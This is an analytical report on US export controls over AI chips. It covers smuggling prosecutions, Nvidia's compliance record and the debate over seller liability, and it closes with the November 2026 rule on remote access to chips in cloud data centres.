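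The Justice Department says at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers in this case went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure covers only part of the diversion, and the true total could be much higher. The $2.5 billion that press reports often give as the size of the smuggling case is the value of all the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025.

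In October 2026 Sun, a Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Reports of his conviction refer to this plea, not a trial verdict. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty and had a trial date of 2 November 2026, but there appears to be no reported verdict. Chang remains a fugitive. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven despite Sun's plea.

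### Greg Lui

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying Lui had allegedly sold technology to the Chinese government.

Lui and others allegedly bought servers with A100s and H100s from American manufacturers in 2023 and 2024, used false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, and had freight forwarders send the servers to China. One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email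 that all 27 had gone to China.

Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to the indictment cited in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, and has not been convicted.

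### What the schemes have in common

| Case | Goods | Route to China | Scheme began | Arrests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 A100s exported, two further shipments stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | September 2023 | November 2025 | Charged |
| Gatekeeper: Hsu | $160 million of H100s and H200s, of which about $50 million arrived | Singapore and Malaysia | October 2024 | May 2025 | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company |
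| Gatekeeper: Gong and Yuan | Relabelled Nvidia chips, over $30 million seized | From US warehouses, partly through Hong Kong | November 2023 or earlier | November and December 2025 | Charged |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | About October 2023 | March 2026 | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Lui | Over $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | 2023 | October 2026 | Charged |

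In each case, an intermediary between the supplier and the Chinese customer allegedly lied about where the goods were going. Most of the schemes also routed the goods through Southeast Asia. Exporters could ship there without a licence at the time, so the false papers only had to convince the seller.

The November 2026 rule closes part of this route because its licence requirement for Southeast Asia lets BIS examine many buyers before the servers leave. A smuggler can still lie in the documents supporting a licence application, but has to deceive the government as well as the seller.

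Some buyers were much more convincing than others. The Thai company in the Super Micro case placed orders on the scale of a real data centre business, and insiders allegedly helped with its paperwork. Hao Global had a vacant office, and Janford was nominally an estate agency. A supplier that visited either address, or asked what the company wanted with AI chips, might have become suspicious. These two cases suggest even basic checks would catch some smugglers, if every supplier in the chain did them.

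The arrests came late. Agents caught Hsu about six months after his first shipment, but the other schemes ran for roughly two years or more before anyone was arrested. Ward, a Reuters journalist, reported that prosecutors traced the Gatekeeper network back to at least November 2023, two years before the arrests of Gong and Yuan. In the Lui case, the gap was 33 to 45 months, depending on when in 2023 the scheme began. Investigators may have good reasons to wait, such as identifying more members of a network, but in the meantime the customer in China can train models on the chips.

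### What prosecutors recovered and whom they reached

The hardware that reached China was worth much more than what the government has seized. The $510 million in the Super Micro case, the $300 million in the Lui case and the $50 million that Hsu sent to China add up to at least $860 million. The government has announced seizures of a little over $50 million, all in Operation Gatekeeper, or about $1 for every $17 of hardware that reached China.

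This ratio is rough because it leaves out the Florida case, where the Justice Department gave no value for the chips, and counts only a few weeks of the Super Micro shipments. Much of the $860 million also comes from unproven allegations. Better figures still seem unlikely to reverse the conclusion, because there is no public report of American officers recovering servers in either of the two largest cases.

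None of the cases involved getting chips back from China. The New Jersey seizure took place in a warehouse before export, and Commerce agents stopped another of Hsu's shipments, containing 32 chips, in Atlanta. Prosecutors may have more success recovering money. If a court convicts Lui, for example, the government could seek the $176 million that Earthmade received, or whatever is left of it.

The people arrested were also the ones US agents could easily reach. The four cases have eleven individual defendants, ten of whom were arrested in the United States. The eleventh, Chang, is a citizen of Taiwan and still at large. The executives of the Thai company allegedly placed the orders and helped write the false records, but neither they nor the customers in China were among those charged in March 2026. The Gatekeeper charges similarly describe employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a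 Chinese AI company as conspirators, but the two men facing those charges were arrested in New York and Virginia.

Prosecuting smugglers can therefore remove the American end of a network and leave the rest in place. The customers still want chips and can still pay for them. It is hard to tell from court records how quickly they can find another middleman, but setting up a company like Hao Global takes little time or capital.

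### How well sellers' own checks have worked

The Super Micro case is a problem for the view that honest sellers need only watch for dishonest customers. Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice-president and director of the company. If the allegations are true, its compliance staff had to catch someone who knew how the company approved orders and could vouch for the buyer.

The case also partly supports Nvidia's position. Super Micro did audit the buyer's warehouse, and the defendants went to great trouble to fool the auditors. They then allegedly tried to fool a Commerce Department officer in the same way, even though the officer had legal powers that no private company has. If a warehouse of replicas could mislead a government inspector, it is harder to blame a seller for missing it. The better lesson may be about the type of check, since counting boxes and reading serial numbers verifies only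 the labels. Nvidia's tracking tool is more promising because it is meant to confirm the identity and location of the chips themselves, though the company has promised it for only some data centres.

Nvidia's record of spotting diversion is not reassuring either. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that Huang spent years insisting there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, and cites one such statement from mid-May 2025. That same month, agents seized the relabelled Nvidia chips in New Jersey and, according to prosecutors, $510 million of Super Micro servers were in the last stage of shipment to China. If Huang was sincere, Nvidia's checks had missed diversion on a very large scale.

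Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for suspected diversion, can be read as evidence for or against relying on sellers' checks. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after the firm blocked some inspections of shipments, which is how a seller's checks ought to work. But by then Megaspeed had become one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia, and Grunewald puts its purchases at $4.6 billion or more. Huang has also acknowledged an affair with a Megaspeed executive, which he did not report to Nvidia's board or the government. He denies giving her sensitive company information.

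Nobody has shown that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Nvidia says it has found no proof, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of 1 December. But the episode shows that this approach depends heavily on the seller's willingness to investigate a customer that brings in billions of dollars.

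Nvidia's claim to have helped prosecutors is plausible but hard to check. In the Lui case, an FBI official thanked "private sector" partners without naming any. None of the Justice Department's announcements credits a tip from Nvidia, although prosecutors often have reason to keep their sources confidential.

The claim that smuggling is a losing proposition looks weaker. It may well be true for Hsu and Sun, who face prison. But customers allegedly kept paying hundreds of millions of dollars for the chips, so the lack of official support evidently did not make them worthless.

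### Schemes that nobody caught

The criminal cases probably cover a small part of the trade. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to about 1.5 million chips if they were all B200s, or about 2.1 million if they were all H200s, an older model.

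The prices in the Lui case allow a crude comparison. At $281,000 for a server with eight chips, each chip costs about $35,000, so the $860 million of diverted hardware would amount to about 25,000 chips, less than 2% of the lower estimate. If the Thai company sent all $2.5 billion of its servers to China, the total rises to about 81,000 chips, or 5%. SemiAnalysis has not published a breakdown of its figure, so these percentages could be well off. But even using the 81,000 figure, its estimate would have to be nearly 20 times too high for the prosecuted schemes to account for all of the smuggling.

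The four cases are part of a criminal record that had reached six investigations by November 2026. They may also give a skewed picture of smuggling, because American investigators are most likely to find schemes that use American companies, warehouses and bank accounts. A distributor in Singapore that buys servers from a factory in Taiwan and resells them to China may leave them much less evidence to find. An American middleman appears in almost every case, but such middlemen may be less common in schemes that go undetected.

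Court records also don't show how much smuggling sellers prevented. If a distributor turns away a suspicious buyer, there is usually no shipment and no prosecution. A large number of refused orders would be good evidence for relying on sellers' own checks, especially if the same buyers had not gone to another supplier, but sellers would have to release those figures themselves.

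## The case for making chip sellers answer for their customers

Smugglers are easy to replace, but nearly every advanced AI server that reaches a barred user has passed through one of a few chip designers and server makers, which are hard to replace. Nvidia's critics in Congress and the US government argue that these companies should be held responsible for a diversion if they ignored warning signs.

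The US government can punish sellers much more easily than a foreign reseller with no American assets. Nvidia and Super Micro have their headquarters in California and need American permission to trade abroad.

Sellers also see evidence that officials don't. A customs officer sees one crate and its paperwork, while a seller can see all of a customer's orders and ask where everything will go. The Thai buyer in the Super Micro case, which Bloomberg has identified as OBON, was a small firm. Yet its $2.5 billion of purchases made it the eleventh-largest customer worldwide in 2024 and 2025, according to *Siam.AI Cloud คือใคร*, from the Thai news site MGR Online.

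Checking a buyer should cost a seller less than it would cost a regulator, because the seller is already negotiating with the buyer and can refuse to ship. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, Nvidia makes buyers of its high-end servers certify how and where they will use the machines and accept in-person inspections. But Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local sales staff, who have an incentive to sell.

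Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that the legal and finance departments also support compliance. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company probably had the controls of "a video game chip making company" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). The threat of liability would give Nvidia a financial reason to improve its controls.

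### How inattention becomes liability

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, so it is not the exporter when a distributor later sends a server to Shanghai. To hold Nvidia liable for that shipment, BIS would normally have to show that Nvidia sold the chips knowing that someone was about to break the rules or intended to. It is enough that Nvidia was aware this was highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if Nvidia deliberately avoided the facts.

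BIS usually tries to establish that awareness through red flags. A seller that notices one must investigate the end use, the end user and the final destination. If the answers don't resolve the concern, BIS tells the seller to request an advisory opinion or apply for a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Shipping anyway gives BIS a good argument that the seller knew what was likely to happen.

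Carelessness may still go unpunished. Suppose a buyer refuses to name its data centre, and the refusal sits unread in a salesman's inbox. The company has been negligent, but BIS may struggle to prove that anyone knew of a problem. BIS has a much stronger case if the compliance team reads the refusal and approves the order.

Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. That defence is narrower than the legal test, because a seller can lack that belief and still be aware of a high probability of diversion. Nvidia can also know things that Huang doesn't, because American law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work.

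Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under criminal investigation, shows why this matters. Jensen Huang testified that he learned of government inquiries into the firm "sometime in 2024" (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). In June 2025 a Commerce Department official and Singaporean police questioned Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, and the police took her passport. Nvidia put the firm on its no-sale list that month, though Jensen Huang says he found out only later. The New York Times called Nvidia about Megaspeed in September (Mickle, Swanson and colleagues, *Jensen Huang carried a secret for more than a year*).

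Shipping records show more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips going to Megaspeed in the eight months after July 2025, according to The Business Times, even though Nvidia had officially stopped supplying the company. It would be hard for Nvidia to claim that it had no doubts about Megaspeed. But BIS would have to prove that Megaspeed diverted the chips, which Megaspeed denies, and that Nvidia had a part in the deliveries. Server makers may have shipped some of the chips without asking Nvidia.

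### The May 2025 red flags for data centres

In May 2025 BIS published guidance on how smugglers divert AI chips, including warning signs specific to data centres and cloud providers. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* highlights one of these signs, a buyer that lacks the power, cooling or floor space for the chips it has ordered. A seller can check this with arithmetic, and the law firm advises suppliers to verify it independently.

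It also advises them to look at the buyer's business history, technical ability and ownership, and to ask who else will use the chips. Suppliers should be suspicious if the buyer, the recipient and the company paying are unconnected, or if someone asks for goods to be relabelled or repackaged.

Many of these signs appear in the prosecutions. In another case, from August 2025, the two operators of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, allegedly sent chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. They had set up the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips. They allegedly described the chips as EAR99 goods and named freight forwarders as the final users. The company also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

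| Warning sign | Where it allegedly appeared |
|---|---|
| Buyer with no relevant business history | Janford Realtor, nominally an estate agency |
| Company formed just after a new control | ALX Solutions |
| Freight forwarder named as the final user | ALX Solutions |
| Payment from a company not named as a recipient | ALX Solutions |
| New labels or packaging | Operation Gatekeeper and Super Micro |
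| Too little power, cooling or space | OBON, in the view of US officials |

The warning signs are much easier to recognise after an arrest, because plenty of honest AI companies are also new, have investors abroad and ship through Singapore. Morrison Foerster therefore says that no single measure is sufficient in every case, and that a compliance programme lacking one measure is not necessarily inadequate. Sellers can use the guidance to decide which customers to question, but they still have to judge whether the answers are good enough.

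### Stricter checks for chip foundries

Foundries make chips to other companies' designs and may not know how powerful the finished product will be. A designer working for a barred customer can lie about it.

BIS first tried to solve this with a red flag that, from October 2023, required foundries to be suspicious of any chip product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the control threshold. A designer could also order a chip just below the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Even if a foundry wanted to investigate, its contract might bar it from analysing the design.

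The due diligence rule of January 2025 created a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are controlled, wherever in the world they are going. BIS based the new system on facts that companies can verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the firm that packages the chip.

The easiest way to overcome the presumption is to work with a designer BIS trusts. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, which companies must apply to join. The rule also created a temporary category of "authorised" designers for companies that have headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries and no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Authorised designers must give the foundry information about their orders, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

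Until 13 April 2026, companies that met these conditions were authorised automatically. After that, the rule also required them to apply for approved status, and authorised them for only 180 days from the date they applied. A designer that applied on 1 May 2026 would have lost its authorised status on 28 October. If BIS had not approved it by then, its foundry would have needed a licence or another way to overcome the presumption.

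BIS can enforce a rule like this without proving what a foundry's managers suspected. It could ask server makers for something similar, such as proof of a customer's electricity supply before a large delivery.

### Could OBON have used the servers?

OBON is the best-documented test of the power check so far. US officials argue that the servers it ordered needed about 100 megawatts of data centre space, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI capacity. Nvidia replies that a start-up's plan to grow is not a red flag. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) relays both arguments from Bloomberg.

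The officials' estimate is plausible. In the Lui case, the price of a server with eight H100s was $281,000. If OBON paid the same, $2.5 billion would have bought about 8,900 servers. Each can draw roughly 10 kilowatts, so together they would need about 89 megawatts, or a little over 100 with cooling. Newer chips would change the price and the power draw, but the order would probably still be large.

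OBON's known facilities were much smaller. In July 2024 it took space in a Bangkok data centre owned by OneAsia. Structure Research's *OBON partners with OneAsia for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* (2024) describes the contract as "multi-megawatt". The plan was to install "4K" clusters of H100s. If "4K" means about 4,000 chips, one cluster would need roughly 5 megawatts before cooling.

| | Power |
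|---|---|
| One cluster of 4,000 H100s | About 5 MW |
| OBON's orders, as officials estimate | About 100 MW |
| Space for rent in Bangkok's carrier-neutral data centres, December 2024 | About 105 MW |
| All data centres operating in Thailand, 2024 | About 350 MW |
| Data centres that Thailand approved in 2025 | About 2,066 MW |

The national figures come from Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit*. Officials may even have been generous to OBON, since the 350 megawatts covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. OBON would have needed more than a quarter of the country's 2024 capacity.

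Some evidence also supports Nvidia. PR Newswire's *OneAsia and OBON Unveil Thailand's First 4K Supercomputing Clusters* records that OBON spoke publicly in 2024 of "ambitious expansion plans". MGR Online's *"OneAsia" ประกาศผนึกกำลังความร่วมมือ "OBON"* put OBON's planned investment at more than $300 million, though that is only about an eighth of what it later spent.

A better argument for Nvidia rests on the plans of Siam AI, a cloud company that a Thai member of parliament says has the same owners as OBON. In January 2025 Siam AI's chief executive said he hoped to install more than 70 billion baht (about $2.2 billion) of servers for customers that year, according to MGR Online. That is nearly as much as OBON's orders. If OBON was buying for the same customers, the servers might have gone into many different buildings. Siam AI denies any part in selling chips to China.

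Thailand was also expanding quickly. In 2025 it approved about six times its existing capacity, but Mondaq's article stresses that the approvals are plans spread over several years, and most of that capacity did not yet exist. A company has little reason to buy servers years before it can plug them in, since newer chips will soon make them less valuable.

The mismatch was a good reason to question OBON, but it does not prove that Nvidia knew about diversion. BIS would have to prove that the servers went to China, that Nvidia knew how much OBON was ordering, and that Nvidia either recognised that diversion was highly probable or deliberately avoided finding out. Super Micro took the orders, so messages between Super Micro and Nvidia could matter more than any estimate of Thai electricity. BIS would also have trouble applying its May 2025 guidance to earlier deliveries, although the general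 duty to resolve red flags already applied.

BIS has the burden of proof, so Nvidia would not formally have to prove anything. But its best defence would be records showing that someone had asked OBON where the servers would go and received leases, power contracts and customer agreements that matched the delivery dates. For a $2.5 billion order, a growth plan without those documents would be a weak defence.

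### Huang's resignation and Nvidia's new oversight

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including the one with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, according to a Reuters report carried as The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. President Trump had urged the board to bring him back (Peck (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

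The affair shows that the head of a seller can have a personal interest in a customer the company is supposed to be checking, though it does not show that Megaspeed diverted chips. An investigation under Nvidia's independent directors is continuing.

Nvidia has since set up a board committee on national security and export controls, made up only of independent directors. It is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to another board committee, according to Reuters. The Korea Times, however, reports that the new compliance and security officers will answer to Huang. This matters because an officer who answers to the board is better placed to block a sale that the chief executive wants.

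### Bills that would widen sellers' duties

A seller that discovers a diversion generally does not have to tell BIS, although it may get a lower fine if it reports its own violation. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require licence holders to report credible information that an advanced chip had left its declared location, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The bill would also require a way to verify where chips are.

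The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would reward people who report violations with 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. For a fine as large as Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. That much money might appeal to a warehouse worker who sees colleagues swapping serial numbers, or to a compliance officer whose warnings the sales team has ignored.

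Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that Huang had "lobbied hard" to remove chip provisions from the previous year's defence bill, and that senators were trying to pass those measures this year (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). They have until this Congress ends in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed will have to be reintroduced.

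A more ambitious idea is to treat chip companies like banks. EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026) reports that Bong Young-shik, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, said in November that US officials were discussing such rules. His remark is weak evidence that a proposal is coming, but the comparison is useful. American banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and regulators can fine a bank for a poor compliance system without proving that the bank knew about a particular crime.

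A banking-style rule would fix a weakness in the knowledge standard by making it an offence for sellers not to ask about their customers. At present, a seller that investigates its customers creates records that BIS can use against it, while one that asks fewer questions leaves less evidence. The ban on wilful avoidance reduces the advantage of asking less, but BIS has to prove the avoidance was deliberate.

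### Costs, lost sales and resale

Stricter duties could make sellers too cautious. After BIS announced the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told Dell and Super Micro not to deliver AI servers to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia while it worked out how to comply (The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*). A Thai vice-minister warned that new data centres might not be finished if they could not get American approval for chips. Thailand has about 30 under construction, and nothing suggests that most of them are connected to smuggling.

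The pause followed a new licence requirement, so it is not direct evidence of the effects of wider liability. But a seller facing large fines might decide that a small customer in Bangkok was not worth the risk. An honest start-up would have only its plans to show, without the years of accounts and power bills that an established cloud company could produce. BIS could limit this harm by specifying which documents a seller may rely on, as it did for foundries when it set conditions for trusted designers.

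Huang's main objection is that Nvidia cannot follow its chips through several resales. This is fair for a server that a customer secretly sells a year after delivery. It is less convincing for large first deliveries, since the November pause suggests that Nvidia can stop a server maker from shipping to a particular country. Huang also told Bloomberg on 29 October 2026 that the company had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one" (International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'*). If Nvidia counted one customer's chips, it can hardly argue that nobody could expect it to check where others went.

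Dishonest employees are harder to deal with. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with smuggling servers into China. GZERO Media puts the total at 74 servers worth about $40 million. A company with good rules can still employ someone who helps a smuggler get around them. Liability would give the company a reason to take inspections away from sales staff, but a fine would make little sense if it had supervised its employees properly and one of them had deceived it.

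Huang also argues that no company can stop smuggling alone, and says the US government never gave him a defensive intelligence briefing about Alice Huang. Officials may know from intelligence that a buyer is a front even when its documents look perfect to a seller. If BIS wants to hold sellers responsible for customers like that, it will have to warn the sellers before the servers ship.

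## The case for licensing rented computing power

A seller can confirm that its servers reached Jakarta and still not know who is using them. If a barred company can rent the chips there, no one needs to smuggle them or lie about their destination. Supporters of the November 2026 rule therefore want cloud providers to share the responsibility, because providers deal directly with their customers and can end their access.

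INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, rented some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system for about $100 million. The seller was Aivres, a Silicon Valley server builder in which the Chinese company Inspur has a stake. The racks went to Jakarta, and INF Tech rented their 2,304 chips. If Aivres had applied for a licence to export the same racks to Shanghai, the application would have faced a presumption of denial.

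A cloud tenant uploads its code and data, runs the training job and downloads the finished model. The chips do the same arithmetic whoever owns them, so a company that rents 2,304 chips for three months can train the same model as one that buys them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it is worried that such models could help develop weapons or support cyber-espionage. A licence requirement that covers only shipments keeps the chips out of China but doesn't stop companies there from renting chips elsewhere to train these models. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) accordingly presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

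Trade patterns give the argument some support. As BIS tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres serving Chinese customers, who had little reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent lawfully. Import figures can't show whether chips were rented out or smuggled onward, though, and the article says some probably did go on to China.

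An important difference between renting and owning chips is that a provider can cut off a tenant's access. That might make a Chinese tenant in Jakarta less worrying than a Chinese data centre full of the same chips. But the tenant keeps any model it has already trained, so ending the contract after a three-month training run achieves very little. The threat of losing access is more useful against a company that needs rented chips every day to run its models for customers.

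### What section 744.24 covers

The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips. The party sending the chips needs a licence if it knows they are destined for a data centre that provides, or is expected to provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there.

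The control covers the chips in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in entry 4A090. It also covers associated software and technology, and products that contain equally powerful chips but appear elsewhere on the control list, for example because they use encryption.

Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove them from American export controls. Under the EAR's usual "de minimis" rules, a foreign product can escape American jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that resellers cannot rely on those rules if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

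Knowledge has its usual EAR meaning and is judged at the time of the transaction. If a server maker ships to an honest-looking provider in March and the provider finds a Chinese tenant in September, the server maker hasn't broken the rule, but the provider may then need a licence.

The words "to or for" extend the control to intermediaries. Suppose a Japanese company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese carmaker. The carmaker never logs in, but the provider is supplying computing power for the carmaker's benefit. BIS's explanation of the rule also covers a customer that merely takes part in training a model for a D:5 company, or that provides models to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026)).

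The last of these could cover a lot of ordinary business. Read literally, it would apply to a Japanese firm that trained a model for its own use and later licensed it to a Chinese retailer. BIS probably has larger projects in mind, but a provider has to decide which customers to question without being sure of that.

The ownership test is somewhat unclear. Section 744.24 refers to the headquarters of a company and its ultimate parent, while the note on customer checks refers to direct or indirect "ownership or control". Holland & Knight think the note may extend the definition of a parent to anyone who controls the company. For example, if a Shanghai investor holds 30% of a Singapore firm's shares and appoints most of its board, the firm may have no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense. A provider would still have to report the investor's role if a chip seller asked.

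Katten names 24 members of Country Group D:5, whereas Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22. A provider with a tenant from one of the smaller countries should therefore check whether the regulations list that country.

### What 12 million TPP means in hardware

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, but only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Each B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

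| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 95 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips | At least 2.6 million | 5 |

Reaching the threshold would take 95 H100 servers, costing about $27 million at the price in the Lui case, or five GB200 racks, costing about $16 million at the price Indosat paid. The threshold will become cheaper to reach with each generation of chips unless BIS raises it. INF Tech's 32 racks had at least 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

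WilmerHale call the threshold notably low and point out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But that rule counted all the chips a buyer received in a year, while the new threshold counts only the computing power that restricted companies use. A data centre with 20,000 H100s is well below the new threshold if its only Chinese tenant uses 500 of them.

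The calculation also leaves out time. Aggregate TPP is a sum over chips, so on a literal reading a tenant that rents 1,500 H100s for a day (36,000 chip-hours) exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year (about 6.1 million chip-hours) does not. BIS may have chosen this measure because chips are easy to count, but the total is a poor guide to how large a model the tenant can train.

### Two linked sites and one Chinese-owned tenant

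Suppose a Finnish cloud company runs data centres in Helsinki and Oulu. In January 2027 it rents 480 H100s in Helsinki to a Singapore firm whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The firm uses well under half of the site's capacity. BIS says an older control already applies to a restricted tenant that uses more than half, though others dispute this. The 480 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 7.6 million, so nobody needs a licence.

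In June the tenant asks for 320 more chips in Oulu, which add about 5.1 million TPP. Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, so the answer depends on whether they are "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

If the sites work together in this way, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the Finnish company needs a licence before it gives the tenant access. This applies even if the chips in Oulu have served a local university for two years and will stay in the same rack. The company could instead offer 277 chips, which would keep the total at 757 chips, just below the limit.

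It could also keep the two sites separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. This would lawfully avoid the threshold, but it would disadvantage the tenant. Chips working on the same training run have to exchange data constantly, so two isolated groups are generally much less useful for training than one large group.

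If a second Chinese-owned tenant, an unrelated games company, rented 300 chips in Helsinki alongside the original 480, the combined total would pass 12 million, even though neither tenant would come close alone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not make clear whether a provider must combine the totals of separate restricted customers. Katten advises tracking the total for each customer group. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious provider would combine the totals of all restricted customers.

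Crossing the threshold may also affect the provider's other customers. New chips need a licence if they are destined for a data centre that serves restricted companies above the limit, apparently even if those companies will not use the chips. On that reading, a server maker would need a licence to ship servers to the Finnish company for a local hospital to use.

### How a duty on the chip reaches a cloud provider

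BIS claims authority over the American-controlled chips in a Finnish company's building, though it has no general authority over the company's contracts with its customers. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. The company therefore makes a regulated transfer when it gives the customer access, even though the chips never move and the company still has them.

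| Event | Who needs the licence |
|---|---|
| A server maker ships to a provider that it knows will serve restricted companies above the threshold | The server maker |
| A distributor resells servers to such a provider | The distributor |
| A provider with lawfully bought chips later takes a restricted company above the threshold | The party making the transfer, usually the provider |
| A provider was already serving restricted companies at that scale before 19 November 2026 | The provider, within 90 days |

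The provider needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips, for example because it took over the data centre from another company. WilmerHale add that overseas data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

Sellers that ship without a licence on or after 19 November must also warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will require BIS's permission. According to National Law Review, they must also tell the recipient to follow the EAR's guidance on knowing its customers. This notice could later help BIS or a prosecutor prove that the provider knew the rules. Chips that arrived earlier came without such a warning, but the control still applies if their use changes.

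Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (December 2025) warned that companies that only host their tenants' servers may have assumed export controls were not a material concern. The law firm disagreed because American controls apply to the hardware permanently.

The law firm WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its authority to cover remote access through cloud services, but the bill has not become law. BIS's best answer is that an in-country transfer has long included a change of use. That argument works well when a weapons laboratory starts using a university's servers, but a court might hesitate to apply it to a provider that adds another cloud customer.

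### Checking tenants and the presumption of knowledge

To comply, a provider must know who owns its customers, what they are doing and how much computing power they have. The law firm Katten recommends screening customers and their beneficial owners, and asking whether they will train models. It also advises contract terms that prohibit restricted use and resale, and that let the provider audit customers and suspend or terminate their service.

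Existing contracts may not allow this. A reseller that signed a three-year lease on 1,000 chips in 2025 may not be obliged to identify its customers, and may have promised them confidentiality. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that providers may have to amend such contracts, and that their customers may in turn have to change the terms they offer to others.

The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China already requires recipients to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule applies similar checks to data centres that have never dealt with BIS.

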